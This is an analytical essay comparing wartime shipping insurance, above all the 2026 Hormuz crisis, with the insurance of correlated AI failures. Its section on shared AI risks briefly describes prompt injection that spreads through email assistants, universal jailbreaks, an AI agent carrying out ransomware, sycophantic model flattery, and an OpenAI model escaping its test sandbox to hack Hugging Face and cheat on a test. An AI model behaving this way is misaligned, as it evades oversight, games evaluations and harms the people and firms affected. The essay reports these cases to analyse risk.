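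Insurers withdrew more widely ten months later, when many reinsurance contracts came up for renewal on 1 January 2023, rather than after a particular attack. TradeWinds reported that reinsurers insisted on excluding war risks in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus from all of these contracts. At least 12 of the 13 main liability clubs then excluded the war from their fixed-premium policies. They kept their mutual cover, but with lower limits. West P&I, one of the clubs, told members in *Excess War Risks P&I Cover* (2023) that its extra layer of war liability cover would pay up to $80 million per incident in the affected waters, compared with $500 million elsewhere.

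Losses outside shipping may have contributed. Russia had kept about 400 leased aircraft, and World Finance's *The business of insuring conflict* puts the estimated cost at more than $10 billion. Another club, UK P&I, told customers that losses from the war had reduced the world's insurance and reinsurance capacity. That is consistent with Froot and O'Connell's finding that a large disaster makes cover scarcer for customers with no connection to it. Reinsurers might also have decided they could not estimate the danger. The published notices do not show which reason mattered more.

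Japan's government reversed part of the withdrawal within a week. On 23 December 2022, three large Japanese insurers told shipowners that they would stop covering war damage in Russian waters from 1 January. Japan needed winter gas from Russia's Sakhalin-2 project, so officials asked the insurers to take on more risk. According to *Japan Insurers to Maintain Cover for LNG Vessels in Russian Waters* (Shimizu and Obayashi, 2022), the insurers were set to secure 30 billion yen ($224 million) of cover for gas carriers until March, 22 billion of it from overseas reinsurers. That was down from 67 billion yen, so they could cover only about half as many ships at once.

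Ukraine needed longer-term help. In July 2023, Russia left an agreement that protected grain ships, and Ukraine opened its own corridor along the western coast of the Black Sea. Insurers charged about 3% of a ship's value for most voyages, and World Finance reports that rates were at risk of rising again after a Russian attack hit a Liberian-flagged ship at Odesa. In November, the broker Marsh McLennan (2023) announced Unity, a scheme in which Lloyd's insurers sell up to $50 million of hull war cover and a separate amount of war liability cover. Ukrainian state banks fund the first losses, which lets insurers charge much less than the market price, according to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). The scheme later expanded from food to all non-military cargo.

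World Finance estimates that Ukraine's exports have recovered to about 90% of their pre-war level and credits insurance with much of the recovery. But the figure includes goods that left by road and through Danube ports, and ships also needed a safe enough sea route.

### The Red Sea from 2023 to 2025

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of north-western Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in November 2023. Before the Gaza war, the additional premium for the Red Sea was about 0.05%, according to S&P Global. The Joint War Committee widened the listed area on 18 December to allow for the range of Houthi missiles, and rates were 0.5% to 0.7% within two days, as Argus' *Red Sea war risk premiums soar* (2023) reported.

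A rough calculation suggests that insurers charged well above the average loss. The International Transport Forum's *Red Sea crisis impacts global shipping* counted 45 attacks on merchant ships in the Red Sea and Gulf of Aden between mid-November 2023 and 18 March 2024. About 70 ships a day passed through the Bab al-Mandab strait before the war, and about 35 a day a year into the crisis, so attackers targeted between one ship in 200 and one in 100. In the 1980s, 23% of the tankers attacked in the Gulf were total losses. At that rate, total losses in the Red Sea would have cost insurers about 0.12% to 0.24% of a ship's value per voyage. The rest of the premium had to cover repairs, expenses and the possibility that the next month would be worse. Hogarth and Kunreuther's actuaries added a similar margin when experts disagreed about the odds.

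A single attack could still raise rates and lead insurers to withdraw cover. In September 2024, after an attack set the Greek tanker *Sounion* on fire for weeks, quotes rose from 0.7% to as much as 2%. Many smaller insurers stopped offering Red Sea cover, according to a broker cited in Yemen Shabab's *Red Sea insurance costs rise as Houthi threats to shipping grow*. In July 2025, the Houthis sank two ships after months of calm. The rate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, and some underwriters paused cover for some voyages, according to Air Freight News' *Red Sea insurance soars after deadly Houthi ship attacks*.

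After the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025, the war-risk rate fell to about 0.2%, the lowest in two years, but most of the ships that had left the route did not return because their owners still thought it unsafe. Lin (2025) reported 37 transits a day through the strait at the end of November, against more than 70 before the war. Sending refined fuel from the Gulf to north-west Europe through the Red Sea cost $52.31 a tonne in early December, slightly more than the much longer trip around Africa, because shipowners wanted extra pay for the danger.

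### How far prices spread and how fast they fall

War-risk rates rise within days, sometimes before anyone has attacked a ship. Claims take much longer to settle, so the first jump must mostly reflect insurers' fear of future losses rather than a shortage of capital. In August 1990, insurers expecting war in the Gulf raised rates there. The Strauss Center reports that most of the extra premium became profit because the war did little damage to merchant ships.

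Prices also rise for ships and ports that nobody has attacked, usually by less. In January 1991, insuring a voyage to the Saudi port of Ras Tanura cost more than 5% of a ship's insured value, and insuring one to Iran, which was not fighting, cost almost 4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil Tankers Ply Gulf Despite Insurance Costs*. After Israel struck Iran in June 2025, rates rose from 0.2% to 0.7% for Israeli ports, but only from 0.125% to 0.2% for the Persian Gulf, according to S&P Global. Threats can also raise rates. After Ukrainian drones hit tankers linked to Russia in late 2025, Russia threatened to retaliate, and the rate for Ukrainian ports rose from 0.4% to between 0.8% and 1%.

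Part of the increase in rates can disappear quickly. Insurers cut rates after two quiet weeks in 1984, and rates around Iraq fell from 3.5% after the American invasion of 2003 to 0.25% by early 2004. Rates take longer to return to their old level, as one would expect of insurers with weak priors. In late 2025, the Red Sea rate was still four times its level before the Gaza war.

### When cover disappears instead of becoming expensive

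The Strauss Center, writing in about 2008, concluded from the Gulf wars that somebody would always insure a ship for the right price. Later events support this only in part. Grishin says that if a ship is very likely to be hit, an accurate premium might be 25% to 50% of its value, and insurers may refuse to quote because no owner could afford it. Owners who sail without war cover bear the risk to the ship and, Koh and Nightingale explain, could also become liable for pollution, wreck removal, cargo and crew.

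Insurers refuse cover less often when contracts are short, because an underwriter who misjudges the danger can raise the price a week later. An insurer that sells a year of AI cover can't raise the price until the year ends, so it has more reason to exclude a risk it cannot price. Ship insurers lost some of their flexibility when their reinsurers withdrew in January 2023, and customers without mutual cover were affected most.

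Governments can also end cover without any attack. Sanctions in 2012 barred the main liability clubs, which together insure more than 95% of the world's tanker tonnage, from providing liability insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude. Shipowners could not buy this cover from the clubs at any price, whereas in 1984 they could still buy cover for Kharg at 7.5% while missiles were hitting tankers.

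## Whether insurance stopped shipping in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf and normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Shipping there almost stopped after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Insurers cancelled war-risk cover that week, and some people blamed them for the halt. Insurers replied that cover was on sale throughout and that ships stopped because crews feared for their lives. If insurers can stop a trade just by changing their minds, a frightening AI failure might lead them to do similar damage to firms whose AI works well. The evidence from Hormuz mostly supports the insurers' account of March, but insurance mattered more for some ships later in the year.

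### From the first strikes to November

On 1 March, the day after the first strikes, at least 150 ships were anchored around the strait. Attacks had already damaged at least three tankers and killed a seafarer, according to *Ship War Risk Insurance Canceled After Iran Strikes* (Chow and Lerh, 2026). The same day, the Oslo-based liability insurer Skuld cancelled war cover in the Gulf and warned that reinsurers would soon withdraw capacity, according to *Skuld P&I cancels war risk cover in Mideast Gulf* (Argus Media, 2026).

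The week before the war, most war-risk insurance rates were between 0.15% and 0.25% of a ship's value. Lloyd's List reported that they reached about 1% on Monday 2 March, and that some underwriters stopped giving no-claims discounts. By mid-March the rate was about 5%, according to Insurance Journal. Lin (2026) reported in *War cover available for Hormuz trades but transit challenges remain* that an average of 135 ships a day crossed the strait in February, and fewer than 10 a day in early March.

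A ceasefire began on 8 April but did not end the fighting. Four days later, two empty oil tankers approached the strait and turned back as peace talks collapsed, according to *Oil Tankers U-Turn In Hormuz As US-Iran Talks Break Down* (Soon, 2026). Traffic recovered only after the two governments signed an interim deal on 17 June. The broker Marsh told Lin that rates fell from 4.5–6% to 3–4%. On 24 June, 78 ships crossed, the most since the war began, according to *Hormuz traffic rises to near-wartime high of 78 ships* (S&P Global, 2026).

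The deal lasted three weeks, until President Trump declared it "over" on 8 July after attacks on three tankers. Two weeks later, Marsh put insurance rates at 7.5% to 10%, according to S&P Global's *Middle East shipping insurance costs rise on Hormuz risks* (2026).

| Period | Usual quotes for Hormuz | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| February | 0.15% to 0.25% | 135 ships a day |
| Around 8 March | 1% to 3% | 4 ships on 8 March |
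| Early June | 4.5% to 6%, with some near 10% | Fewer than 5 recorded ships a day |
| Late June | 3% to 4% | 78 ships on 24 June |
| 8 and 9 July | 2% to 6% | 48 ships on 8 July |
| Late September | 6% to 9% | Oil flows returning towards pre-war levels |

Ship counts increasingly understated traffic as the war went on, because many crews switched off the transponders that broadcast a ship's position. In late July, 70% of the traffic could not be traced by transponder, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence's *Strait of Hormuz Brief* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reported six visible commodity ships on 8 September, compared with about 125 a day before the war. Yet by early October JPMorgan estimated that 17.5 million barrels of oil a day were flowing through the Gulf, as Longley (2026) reported in *No Lights, No Radio*.

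Attacks increased again in October. Attackers struck six ships on 11 October, and on 15 October *Hormuz sinking hands marine war underwriters another total loss as attacks surge* (Sellers, 2026) reported the second total loss. By 19 November at least two seafarers were missing after that week's attacks. Even so, *Iran Intensifies Hormuz Tanker Attacks Just as Oil Prices Slide* (Longley, Soon and MacDonald, 2026) reported that Middle Eastern oil exports had approached pre-war levels and that the price of Brent crude had fallen by about a fifth that month. Exports had recently dipped, but it was unclear whether the attacks were responsible.

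### The case that insurers closed the strait

CSIS calls the closure a straightforward case of Iranian military force, but also describes the withdrawal of insurance as "a major factor". It argues that when the liability clubs' war cover ended on 5 March, the economic risk became too high for shipowners, even if they could find willing crews.

Richard Meade, editor-in-chief of Lloyd's List, made a different argument in July, nearly five months into the war. He wrote in the publication's *The Daily View* that insurers' willingness to cover voyages might be becoming a bigger constraint than attacks or blockades. By then, some underwriters were avoiding any ship connected to Saudi ports, cargoes or businesses. Because his argument is about conditions in July, it offers little support for the claim that insurers caused the halt in March.

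CSIS and the insurers also disagree about what the clubs cancelled. The Lloyd's Market Association says that nobody can cancel the clubs' liability cover and that only a small number of fixed-premium policies for charterers ended. Insurers then offered most of those charterers new terms at a new price. Lin likewise reported that the cancelled policies were typically charterers' war cover and that mutual cover, which most large shipowners have, was unaffected. The simplest explanation is that clubs cancelled some war cover, as CSIS says, but most owners of large tankers kept their liability insurance.

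Losing fixed-premium cover could still have delayed some voyages, because a charterer might not hire a ship until it had a new quote. Hull war insurers also sent cancellation notices, but Dorothea Ioannou, who runs the American Club, another liability club, told Lin that cancellation "does not mean insurers pull out of the market".

### The case that danger closed it

In the week after the war began, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed the main insurers in the Lloyd's marine war market. Of those that responded, 88% were still willing to insure hulls against war and more than 90% were willing to insure cargo. The association did not publish the number of responses, so 88% could mean seven insurers out of eight or 88 out of 100. The association represents the companies that people were blaming, and insurers that had stopped selling may have been less likely to respond. The survey asked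 about willingness to sell, and an insurer could be willing only at a price that few owners would pay.

Other defenders of the insurers had a similar interest. Andrew James of the broker Gallagher told World Finance that cover had always been available but that captains and crews, who now have up-to-date information about attacks, were refusing to sail. Patrick Tiernan, chief executive of Lloyd's, said shipowners rarely asked for Hormuz cover in March because they were focused on safety.

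Shipowners had safety reasons to avoid the strait. On 4 March, the consultancy EOS Risk raised the threat there to "extreme", the highest of its five levels. On 13 March, the liability club West P&I's *Current threat level in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) passed on EOS Risk's advice to postpone all crossings. By 23 March, the Lloyd's Market Association had counted at least 11 deaths, and the war had affected about 20,000 seafarers.

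### What owners did when they could buy cover

Traffic collapsed before the clubs' cancellations took effect on 5 March. The 150 ships were at anchor on 1 March, and Lloyd's List's *Daily Briefing 3 March 2026* (2026) reported that crossings had already collapsed. The cancellations could still have deterred some owners, because a ship that entered the Gulf on 3 March might still have been there on 5 March, and a careful owner would have planned for that. But most owners could have asked for a new quote, and attacks on nearby ships were a more immediate reason to stop.

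Owners who bought the new cover provide better evidence. At least four tanker companies, most of them Greek, had bought it by 9 March but remained wary of crossing, according to S&P Global's *Tankers take insurance at record premiums; yet stay away from Hormuz* (2026). An executive at an Asian tanker company said it had also bought cover but had no plans to cross unless the conflict eased. These accounts are few and mostly anonymous, but the owners had already paid for insurance, so neither its price nor its availability was keeping them out.

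Owners also turned down much higher freight rates. The benchmark price for carrying 265,000 tonnes of crude from the Gulf to China rose from $46.04 a tonne on 27 February to $124.14 on 3 March, or by about $20.7 million per voyage, as Lin (2026) reported in *IMO chief urges governments to curb high insurance rates, prompts insurers' backlash*. The benchmark was partly notional because there were so few voyages, but the increase was more than four times the $5 million cost of insuring a $100 million tanker at 5%.

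With oil at $80, that 5% premium adds only about 3% to the cost of the tanker's two million barrels, and a buyer short of oil would probably pay it. But many ships cost more to insure than the one in this example. Maritime Professional's *Maritime Insurance Surges as Iran Conflict Expands* cites a brokerage that valued most tankers at $200 million to $300 million. Insuring a $250 million tanker at 10%, the highest rate usually quoted in July, would cost $25 million. For the same two million barrels, that is $12.50 a barrel, or nearly 16% of the cargo's value.

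In June the shipbroker BRS argued that insurance costs deterred smaller tankers carrying refined products, such as petrol and diesel, more than crude tankers, because wartime freight rates had risen less for refined products (S&P Global, *Hormuz insurance costs deter clean tankers more than crude carriers*, 2026). European tanker sources put insurance rates at 7% to 9% of a ship's value for product tankers and 5% to 5.75% for crude tankers. At 8%, the premium for a $50 million product tanker carrying 40,000 tonnes would be $4 million, or $100 a tonne. The premium for the $100 million crude tanker would be about $19 a tonne at 5%. This is the clearest case in which the price of insurance probably kept away ships that might otherwise have crossed.

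The crossings in March are consistent with either danger or insurance having kept other ships away. The Lloyd's Market Association believed that more than 60% of the traffic had links to Iran or had negotiated Iran's consent. Those ships had less reason to fear Iranian missiles, which fits the danger explanation. But many of the ships entering the Gulf were under sanctions, and such ships are less likely to use London insurers, so those insurers' prices may also have affected them less.

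Legal risks may also have deterred shipowners. Iran warned ships to follow the instructions of its new Persian Gulf Strait Authority or risk attack, while the United States sanctioned the authority. Owners who obeyed Iran to avoid attack therefore risked American penalties. On 24 August the US Treasury also named two Iranian marine insurance and services bodies and warned that accepting their insurance carried sanctions risk even if the shipowner paid nothing, according to Insurance Business' *Hormuz war-risk rates face fresh pressure as Iran-US clashes resume*.

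### The American reinsurance plan

The US government treated insurance as part of the problem. In early March, Trump promised that the government would back insurance for Gulf shipping. On 11 March, the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government agency that finances private projects abroad, announced a $20 billion reinsurance plan with the American insurer Chubb. According to Insurance Journal, the credit-rating agency Moody's doubted that the plan would restart shipping, because it excluded liability cover.

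James told World Finance in early May that the plan was still not running and that there was no real need for it, and Lin wrote in June that it "did not take off rapidly". Recamara (2026) reported in *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* that by late June the plan had grown to $40 billion, with backing from Chubb, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway. Private insurers added capacity too. The Lloyd's insurer Beazley announced a group offering $1 billion of cover in April, and on 19 June Chubb and several Lloyd's insurers launched another, with up to $200 million for a ship and its liabilities and $200 million for cargo.

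None of this visibly increased traffic. In the first ten days of June, after three months of government promises and two months of extra private capacity, fewer than five recorded ships a day crossed the strait. Crossings rose to 25 on 18 June, the day after the interim deal, according to MarineLink's *Oil Shipments Through Hormuz Pick Up on Back End of Ceasefire* (2026). Some of that increase came from ships switching their transponders back on. Because the plan barely operated, its failure is little evidence of whether cheap government cover would have persuaded owners to sail.

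Military help seems to have mattered more. In early March the government had offered naval escorts alongside the reinsurance, but many in the industry doubted that convoys would deter missiles and drones, according to S&P Global's *Marine insurers seek solutions as Gulf shipping threats evolve* (2026). From early summer, the US military worked with shipping companies to plan routes that avoided Iranian mines. Tankers crossed at night, close to the coast of Oman, without lights or phones and with only one radar running. US Central Command said in the autumn that its forces had helped thousands of ships through. Lloyd's List Intelligence found that crude tankers without links to Iran made at least 112 crossings in August, up from 72 in July, while numbers of bulk carriers and container ships changed little. Unlike oil, other cargoes were often not valuable enough to justify the danger and the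 premium.

### The July dispute over prices

On 8 July Arsenio Dominguez, who heads the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, accused insurers of keeping prices near their crisis peak while conditions improved. He wanted governments with influence over insurers to press them for lower prices. The International Union of Marine Insurance replied the next day that prices reflected risk and were "considerably below the peak", and that governments had no role in a competitive international market.

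The union was right that rates had fallen. Marsh's average had dropped by about a third after the June deal, and some brokers had seen rates fall below 2%, from as much as 10% at the height of the conflict, according to gCaptain's *Hormuz War-Risk Cover Climbs as Shipowners Pull Back* (2026). But 2% was still eight times the pre-war rate of 0.25%. The complaint also came soon after attackers hit three tankers on 6 and 7 July, and on the day Dominguez spoke, the IMO urged owners to suspend crossings if they were not safe, according to *Strait of Hormuz oil traffic steady after attacks as IMO urges caution* (Carpenter, Lin and Eqbali, 2026). Two weeks later rates were at least 7.5%, so insurers who had cut slowly could argue that the danger remained.

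A rough calculation of whether the July prices were fair gives Dominguez some support. About 47 ships crossed on 7 July. If as many crossed the day before, attackers hit about one ship in 30 over the two days. If attacked ships were as likely to be total losses as in the 1980s, the chance of a total loss was about 0.7% per crossing. Brokers were quoting premiums of 2% to 6%. Large no-claims discounts narrowed the gap, and the premium also had to cover the risk of ships being trapped in the Gulf, but insurers were probably still charging well above the average loss, as they had in the Red Sea.

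Insurers also had large claims to pay. The reinsurance broker Howden Re estimated in March that the war could cost $2 billion to $3 billion in war, terrorism and political violence claims, more than the $1.5 billion to $2 billion that insurers collect worldwide for such cover each year. Later reporting described more than 70 war-risk claims totaling around $2 billion. David Osler of Lloyd's List expected much higher premium income to offset the claims, according to gCaptain's *Iran War Oil Premium Evaporates as Global Crude Supplies Surge*. Because insurers faced both heavy claims and uncertainty, it is hard to say whether they raised prices mainly to rebuild capital or mainly because they feared more losses.

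### The Red Sea

Iran's restrictions on the strait led Saudi Arabia to pipe about four million barrels of oil a day across the country to Yanbu, on the Red Sea. The Houthis then began attacking Saudi energy sites and ships. *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle* (Saul, 2026) reports that insuring a Saudi-linked tanker for a call at Yanbu cost less than 1% of the ship's value in early July and about 3% by late September. Quotes reached 7% at ports further south, near Yemen.

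Tankers without a Saudi connection paid only 0.2% to 0.3% of the ship's value for insurance to pass through the Red Sea, and often less after discounts. The Houthis had said they would attack only ships linked to Saudi Arabia, and insurers evidently believed them enough to charge other ships a tenth of what they charged Saudi-linked ones. A shock need not make insurance expensive for everyone nearby if insurers can tell which customers are in danger.

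One shipowner's choices also suggest that safety mattered more than the premium. Heidmar was avoiding Saudi Red Sea ports, even though insurance quotes for Hormuz were 6% to 9%, at least twice those for Yanbu, one of the Saudi ports. Its chief executive, Pankaj Khanna, said in September that crossing Hormuz was easier than calling at the Saudi ports because the US military offered some protection in the strait.

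Insurance premiums were high at Yanbu, but Saudi Arabia also shut the pipeline on 11 September after drone attacks, and tankers had not resumed loading two weeks later. Someone comparing only insurance prices with oil shipments could easily have blamed insurers for a stoppage that began with damage on land.

### How far the Hormuz evidence reaches

Hormuz is weak evidence that insurers can halt an industry by raising prices. It does not show what happens when nobody will sell cover, because shipowners could usually still get a quote. The 2012 ban on insuring ships that carried Iranian crude is a closer test of that. The refusals that Meade described in July 2026 fall between the two cases. *Hormuz war risk premiums surpass 10%* (Insurance Day, 2026) reported that quotes of 7.5% to 10% were attracting few buyers at the time, but attacks were also increasing, so price alone may not explain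 the lack of demand.

Insurers could also have influenced owners without refusing to insure them. In July some war underwriters advised shipping companies to pause their voyages, according to Claims Journal's *Sources* (2026). A cancellation notice can have a similar effect, since an owner may take it as a sign that well-informed people expect more attacks. Neither effect would appear in a survey of whether cover was available. It is also unclear how much of the autumn recovery depended on insurance, because nobody has published how many of the ships that crossed with their transponders off had bought war cover.

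The people deciding whether to sail through the strait could die if they were wrong. An accounting firm that uses AI to draft tax returns faces no such danger, and its staff would probably keep using it after a failure at another company. But if the firm's insurer excluded AI and a large client then asked for proof of cover, the missing insurance could be the only thing that stopped the work. Insurers might therefore have more power to interrupt the use of AI than they had over shipping in March 2026, though the events at Hormuz cannot prove this.

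## Why one AI failure could cause thousands of claims

An insurer that covers ships on many routes can absorb a run of attacks in one strait because most of its ships are elsewhere. Covering firms in many countries and industries gives much less protection against a fault in a widely used AI model, because the fault could affect all of them at once. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re considers such losses difficult to model with existing methods. Natural disasters, by contrast, have clearer boundaries in place and time.

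### What a shared cause does to the price

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a $10 million limit and a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. On average 10 customers claim each year, so the expected annual loss is $100 million. If the failures are unrelated, the 1-in-200-year loss is about $190 million, so the insurer needs $90 million of capital on top of the premiums. If that capital costs 8% a year, it adds about $7,200 to the price of each policy, bringing the premium to about $107,000 before expenses and profit.

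Now suppose all 1,000 customers rely on one AI model, and the only risk is a 1% chance that the model fails for all of them. The 1-in-200-year loss becomes the full $10 billion, and the cost of capital raises each customer's premium to about $892,000.

Most insurers would fall in between. Suppose 400 customers use one AI provider, 270 use a second, 210 use a third, and the other 120 use products whose failures are unrelated. Each provider has its own 1% chance of a failure that costs each of its customers the full limit. The largest provider then determines the 1-in-200-year loss.

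| How the losses are related | Expected loss | 1-in-200-year loss | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | $100 million | $190 million | $107,000 |
| Three main providers, failing separately | $100 million | about $4 billion | about $412,000 |
| One cause hits everyone | $100 million | $10 billion | $892,000 |

The price also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. Suppose 0.6 percentage points of each customer's 1% risk come from its own mistakes and 0.4 points from a shared failure. A 0.4% event happens about once in 250 years, so an insurer that prepares only for the 1-in-200-year loss can ignore it and charge about $104,000. If the shared part is 0.6 points, the event happens about once in 167 years, and the same insurer needs capital for the whole $10 billion. A disagreement between experts as small as 0.4% versus 0.6% can therefore make an affordable policy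 almost unsellable. Real insurers also cap their exposure to any single event, so their prices would not jump so abruptly.

Buying reinsurance may only move the loss to another company. If ten insurers each sell 100 of these policies and pass most of the risk to the same reinsurer, that reinsurer faces most of the $10 billion loss. One failure can also trigger several policies held by the same customer. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* warns that a single AI event could lead to simultaneous claims on cyber, crime, directors' and other liability cover. If each of the 1,000 customers held three such policies with $10 million limits, the worst-case loss would be $30 billion.

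### Six causes that many firms could share

Trout and colleagues identify six main sources of accumulation risk in AI. The most obvious is a defect in a foundation model. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed it a week later after users found that the model flattered them and could reinforce delusions. A model can also become unavailable. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had to withdraw it after three days. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a 2026 report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for the risk-modelling company CyberCube, calls this the first time the US government directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. Few businesses can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and it returned on 1 July, but a similar order against an established model could interrupt thousands of businesses.

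A model can cause claims without malfunctioning. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. If criminals gained access to such a model, cyber insurers could face more claims from customers that don't use AI.

The second source is the cloud, the rented computing capacity on which most AI products run. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of it. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia took down many online services for hours, including the AI search engine Perplexity. Customers could lose access to their AI products in such an outage even if the AI models were working.

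Popular tools create a similar dependence. Security researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer records from every AI agent built with Agentforce, a Salesforce product. Criminals have already exploited a flaw in another tool, Langflow, which developers use to build AI applications. Laux and colleagues report that in July 2026 an AI agent used that flaw to break into a company's systems, encrypt a database and demand a ransom. They describe this as the first documented ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish.

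Switching providers would not help if all current models had the same weakness. One possible shared weakness is vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them. Researchers have built versions that spread by instructing an AI email assistant to copy the hidden text into the messages it sends. Others have found "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. As of mid-2026, Trout and colleagues knew of no attack of this type that had caused a major loss outside the laboratory.

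A court can increase the liability of thousands of firms without any change in their software. In 2024, a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered Air Canada to honour a refund that its chatbot had invented. The decision does not bind other courts, but a similar ruling by an appeal court could expose every company in its jurisdiction with a similar chatbot to claims. In February 2025, an American court ruled that the "fair use" exception to copyright did not cover Ross Intelligence, a legal research company, when it trained its AI on a competitor's material. It was the first American ruling to reject that defence for AI training, and Ross appealed.

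The last source is the interaction of many agents, which can cause failures even if each one works as its owner intended. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made the character easier to bring out again. In a 2026 experiment, two agents each correctly judged the same scam to be fake. They then confirmed the judgement with each other instead of checking it independently, and became overconfident about the security of the system they were overseeing. Stock markets have crashed suddenly when trading programs reacted to one another, and businesses whose agents trade with each other might face something similar. This is the hardest of the six risks to price, because insurers have no list of the connections between agents.

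### How many firms depend on the same models

Trout and colleagues say that three providers account for more than 80% of AI deployments. They cite a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that Anthropic has 40% of the business market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% together. The worked example above uses the same shares. Menlo surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025 about how much of their AI work each model did, weighted the answers by company size and compared the results with published finances.

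The 88% is therefore an estimated share of spending on models that companies connect to their own software, not a count of deployments. All the respondents worked at American companies that already used AI, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. The shares also change quickly. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27% in two years.

a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, from another investment firm, gives OpenAI about 56% of spending, so the two firms disagree even about which provider is largest. It also cites a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. If those figures are right, roughly 40% or more of the companies used both.

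That overlap both helps and hurts insurers. A customer with two providers may be able to keep working if one goes offline, but it is exposed to mistakes by either model. A provider with a modest share of spending can still be used by most companies, which matters if a small task, such as answering customers' questions, can lead to a large claim.

Insurers know even less about their own customers. Menlo found that companies bought 76% of their AI applications from outside suppliers in 2025, up from 53% a year earlier, so a customer may not know which model its software uses. Laux and colleagues say that an external scan can show that a company uses Claude, but cannot easily show what for. A company that uses it to summarise meetings poses a much smaller risk than one that lets it approve payments. Trout and colleagues use the 80% figure to argue that the danger is serious, but they also say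 that nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same three providers.

### How much of the risk is already in insurers' books

Insurers would struggle to add up their possible losses from one failed provider, because most of the policies that might pay do not mention AI. The insurance broker Aon estimated in a 2026 fact sheet that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning that it comes from such policies. Trout and colleagues repeat the estimate without explaining how Aon calculated it. It may be roughly right, since few policies cover AI expressly, but insurers cannot tell from it whether the total exposure is $10 billion or $1 trillion.

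Insurers' opinions are only a partial substitute for claims data. The Lloyd's Market Association wrote 65 scenarios for AI losses and asked its members about them in 2025. The 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, provided enough answers to analyse only four scenarios. Many respondents found the questions difficult because insurers collect little information about customers' use of AI and have few claims to study.

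Surveyed underwriters were fairly relaxed about the risk, and only 18% of responses described customers' safety procedures as inadequate. Their most serious concern was bad professional advice, such as an accountancy firm's AI miscalculating a client's tax. For that scenario, 58% thought a loss could reach the full policy limit, compared with 25% for a system failure that interrupted a customer's business. The published percentages suggest that only about 19 people answered the question about bad advice and eight answered the one about system failure. More importantly, underwriters were asked how much of one policy's limit a loss might use. They could reasonably call each loss moderate and still be unprepared for 1,000 of them at once.

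Old policy wording can also make it unclear whether an insurer would pay. Cyber policies often treat deliberate attacks and accidents differently. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal information that would help it cheat on the test. Nobody had ordered an attack, but it wasn't an ordinary accident either. If a widely used agent behaved this way at many companies, their insurers might disagree about how to classify the event, and it could take years of lawsuits to establish the total loss.

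### The CrowdStrike outage of 2024

The best-known recent shared software failure, which did not involve generative AI, happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Excluding Microsoft, Parametrix, which monitors and insures cloud services, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

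Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube estimated that cyber insurers worldwide would pay between $0.4 billion and $1.5 billion. Both companies made these forecasts soon after the outage, before the total claims paid were known.

The insured share was small mainly because large companies had agreed to bear the first part of any loss, and because their limits were low compared with the cost of an outage. Business interruption cover also commonly starts only after a waiting period of several hours. On Parametrix's figures, these terms left the companies with at least $4.3 billion of uninsured losses.

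An AI failure might follow a different pattern. CrowdStrike's customers could see at once that their computers had stopped, but an AI system may give bad advice for months before anyone notices. Clients would then claim under professional liability policies, which have no waiting period. The underwriters in the Lloyd's survey seem to have expected this difference, since they thought bad advice was more likely than downtime to exhaust a policy's limit.

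### What the catastrophe scenarios estimate

Insurers usually prepare for rare disasters by simulating them. A hurricane model, for example, combines thousands of possible storms with the location and value of insured buildings. An equivalent model for AI would need the probability of each type of failure, the customers it would affect, and the amount each would claim. The scenarios published so far usually lack at least one of these.

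Laux and colleagues sort AI events into six families:

- legal disputes over how a model uses data, such as copyright and privacy claims
- wrong or harmful output that a person then acts on
- bad decisions that the AI carries out itself
- physical accidents
- attacks that use or exploit AI
- failures in the AI supply chain, including the loss of a model

They consider the last family among the most likely to affect many companies at once. For each family, they list real incidents and the types of policy that might pay, but leave insurers to check their own policy wording. They do not estimate the probability or cost of any event. According to Bolivar, Gallagher Re's paper also warns of simultaneous losses across industries, but he reports no loss figure from it.

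CyberCube's *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos* gives probabilities for the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums, across cyber insurance as a whole. From its models, CyberCube estimates a 25% chance that the ratio will be 10 percentage points worse than planned, a 10% chance that it will be 20 points worse, and a low-single-digit percentage chance that it will be 30 points worse. For an insurer with $1 billion of premiums, 20 points would mean another $200 million of claims. These figures cover every cause of cyber losses, so they do not show how much AI adds.

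The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw* puts insured cyber losses at about $500 million in 2019 and at $4 billion to $6 billion a year by 2025. The $10 billion loss in the worked example would equal about two years of claims at the 2025 rate. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain, but not much larger ones.

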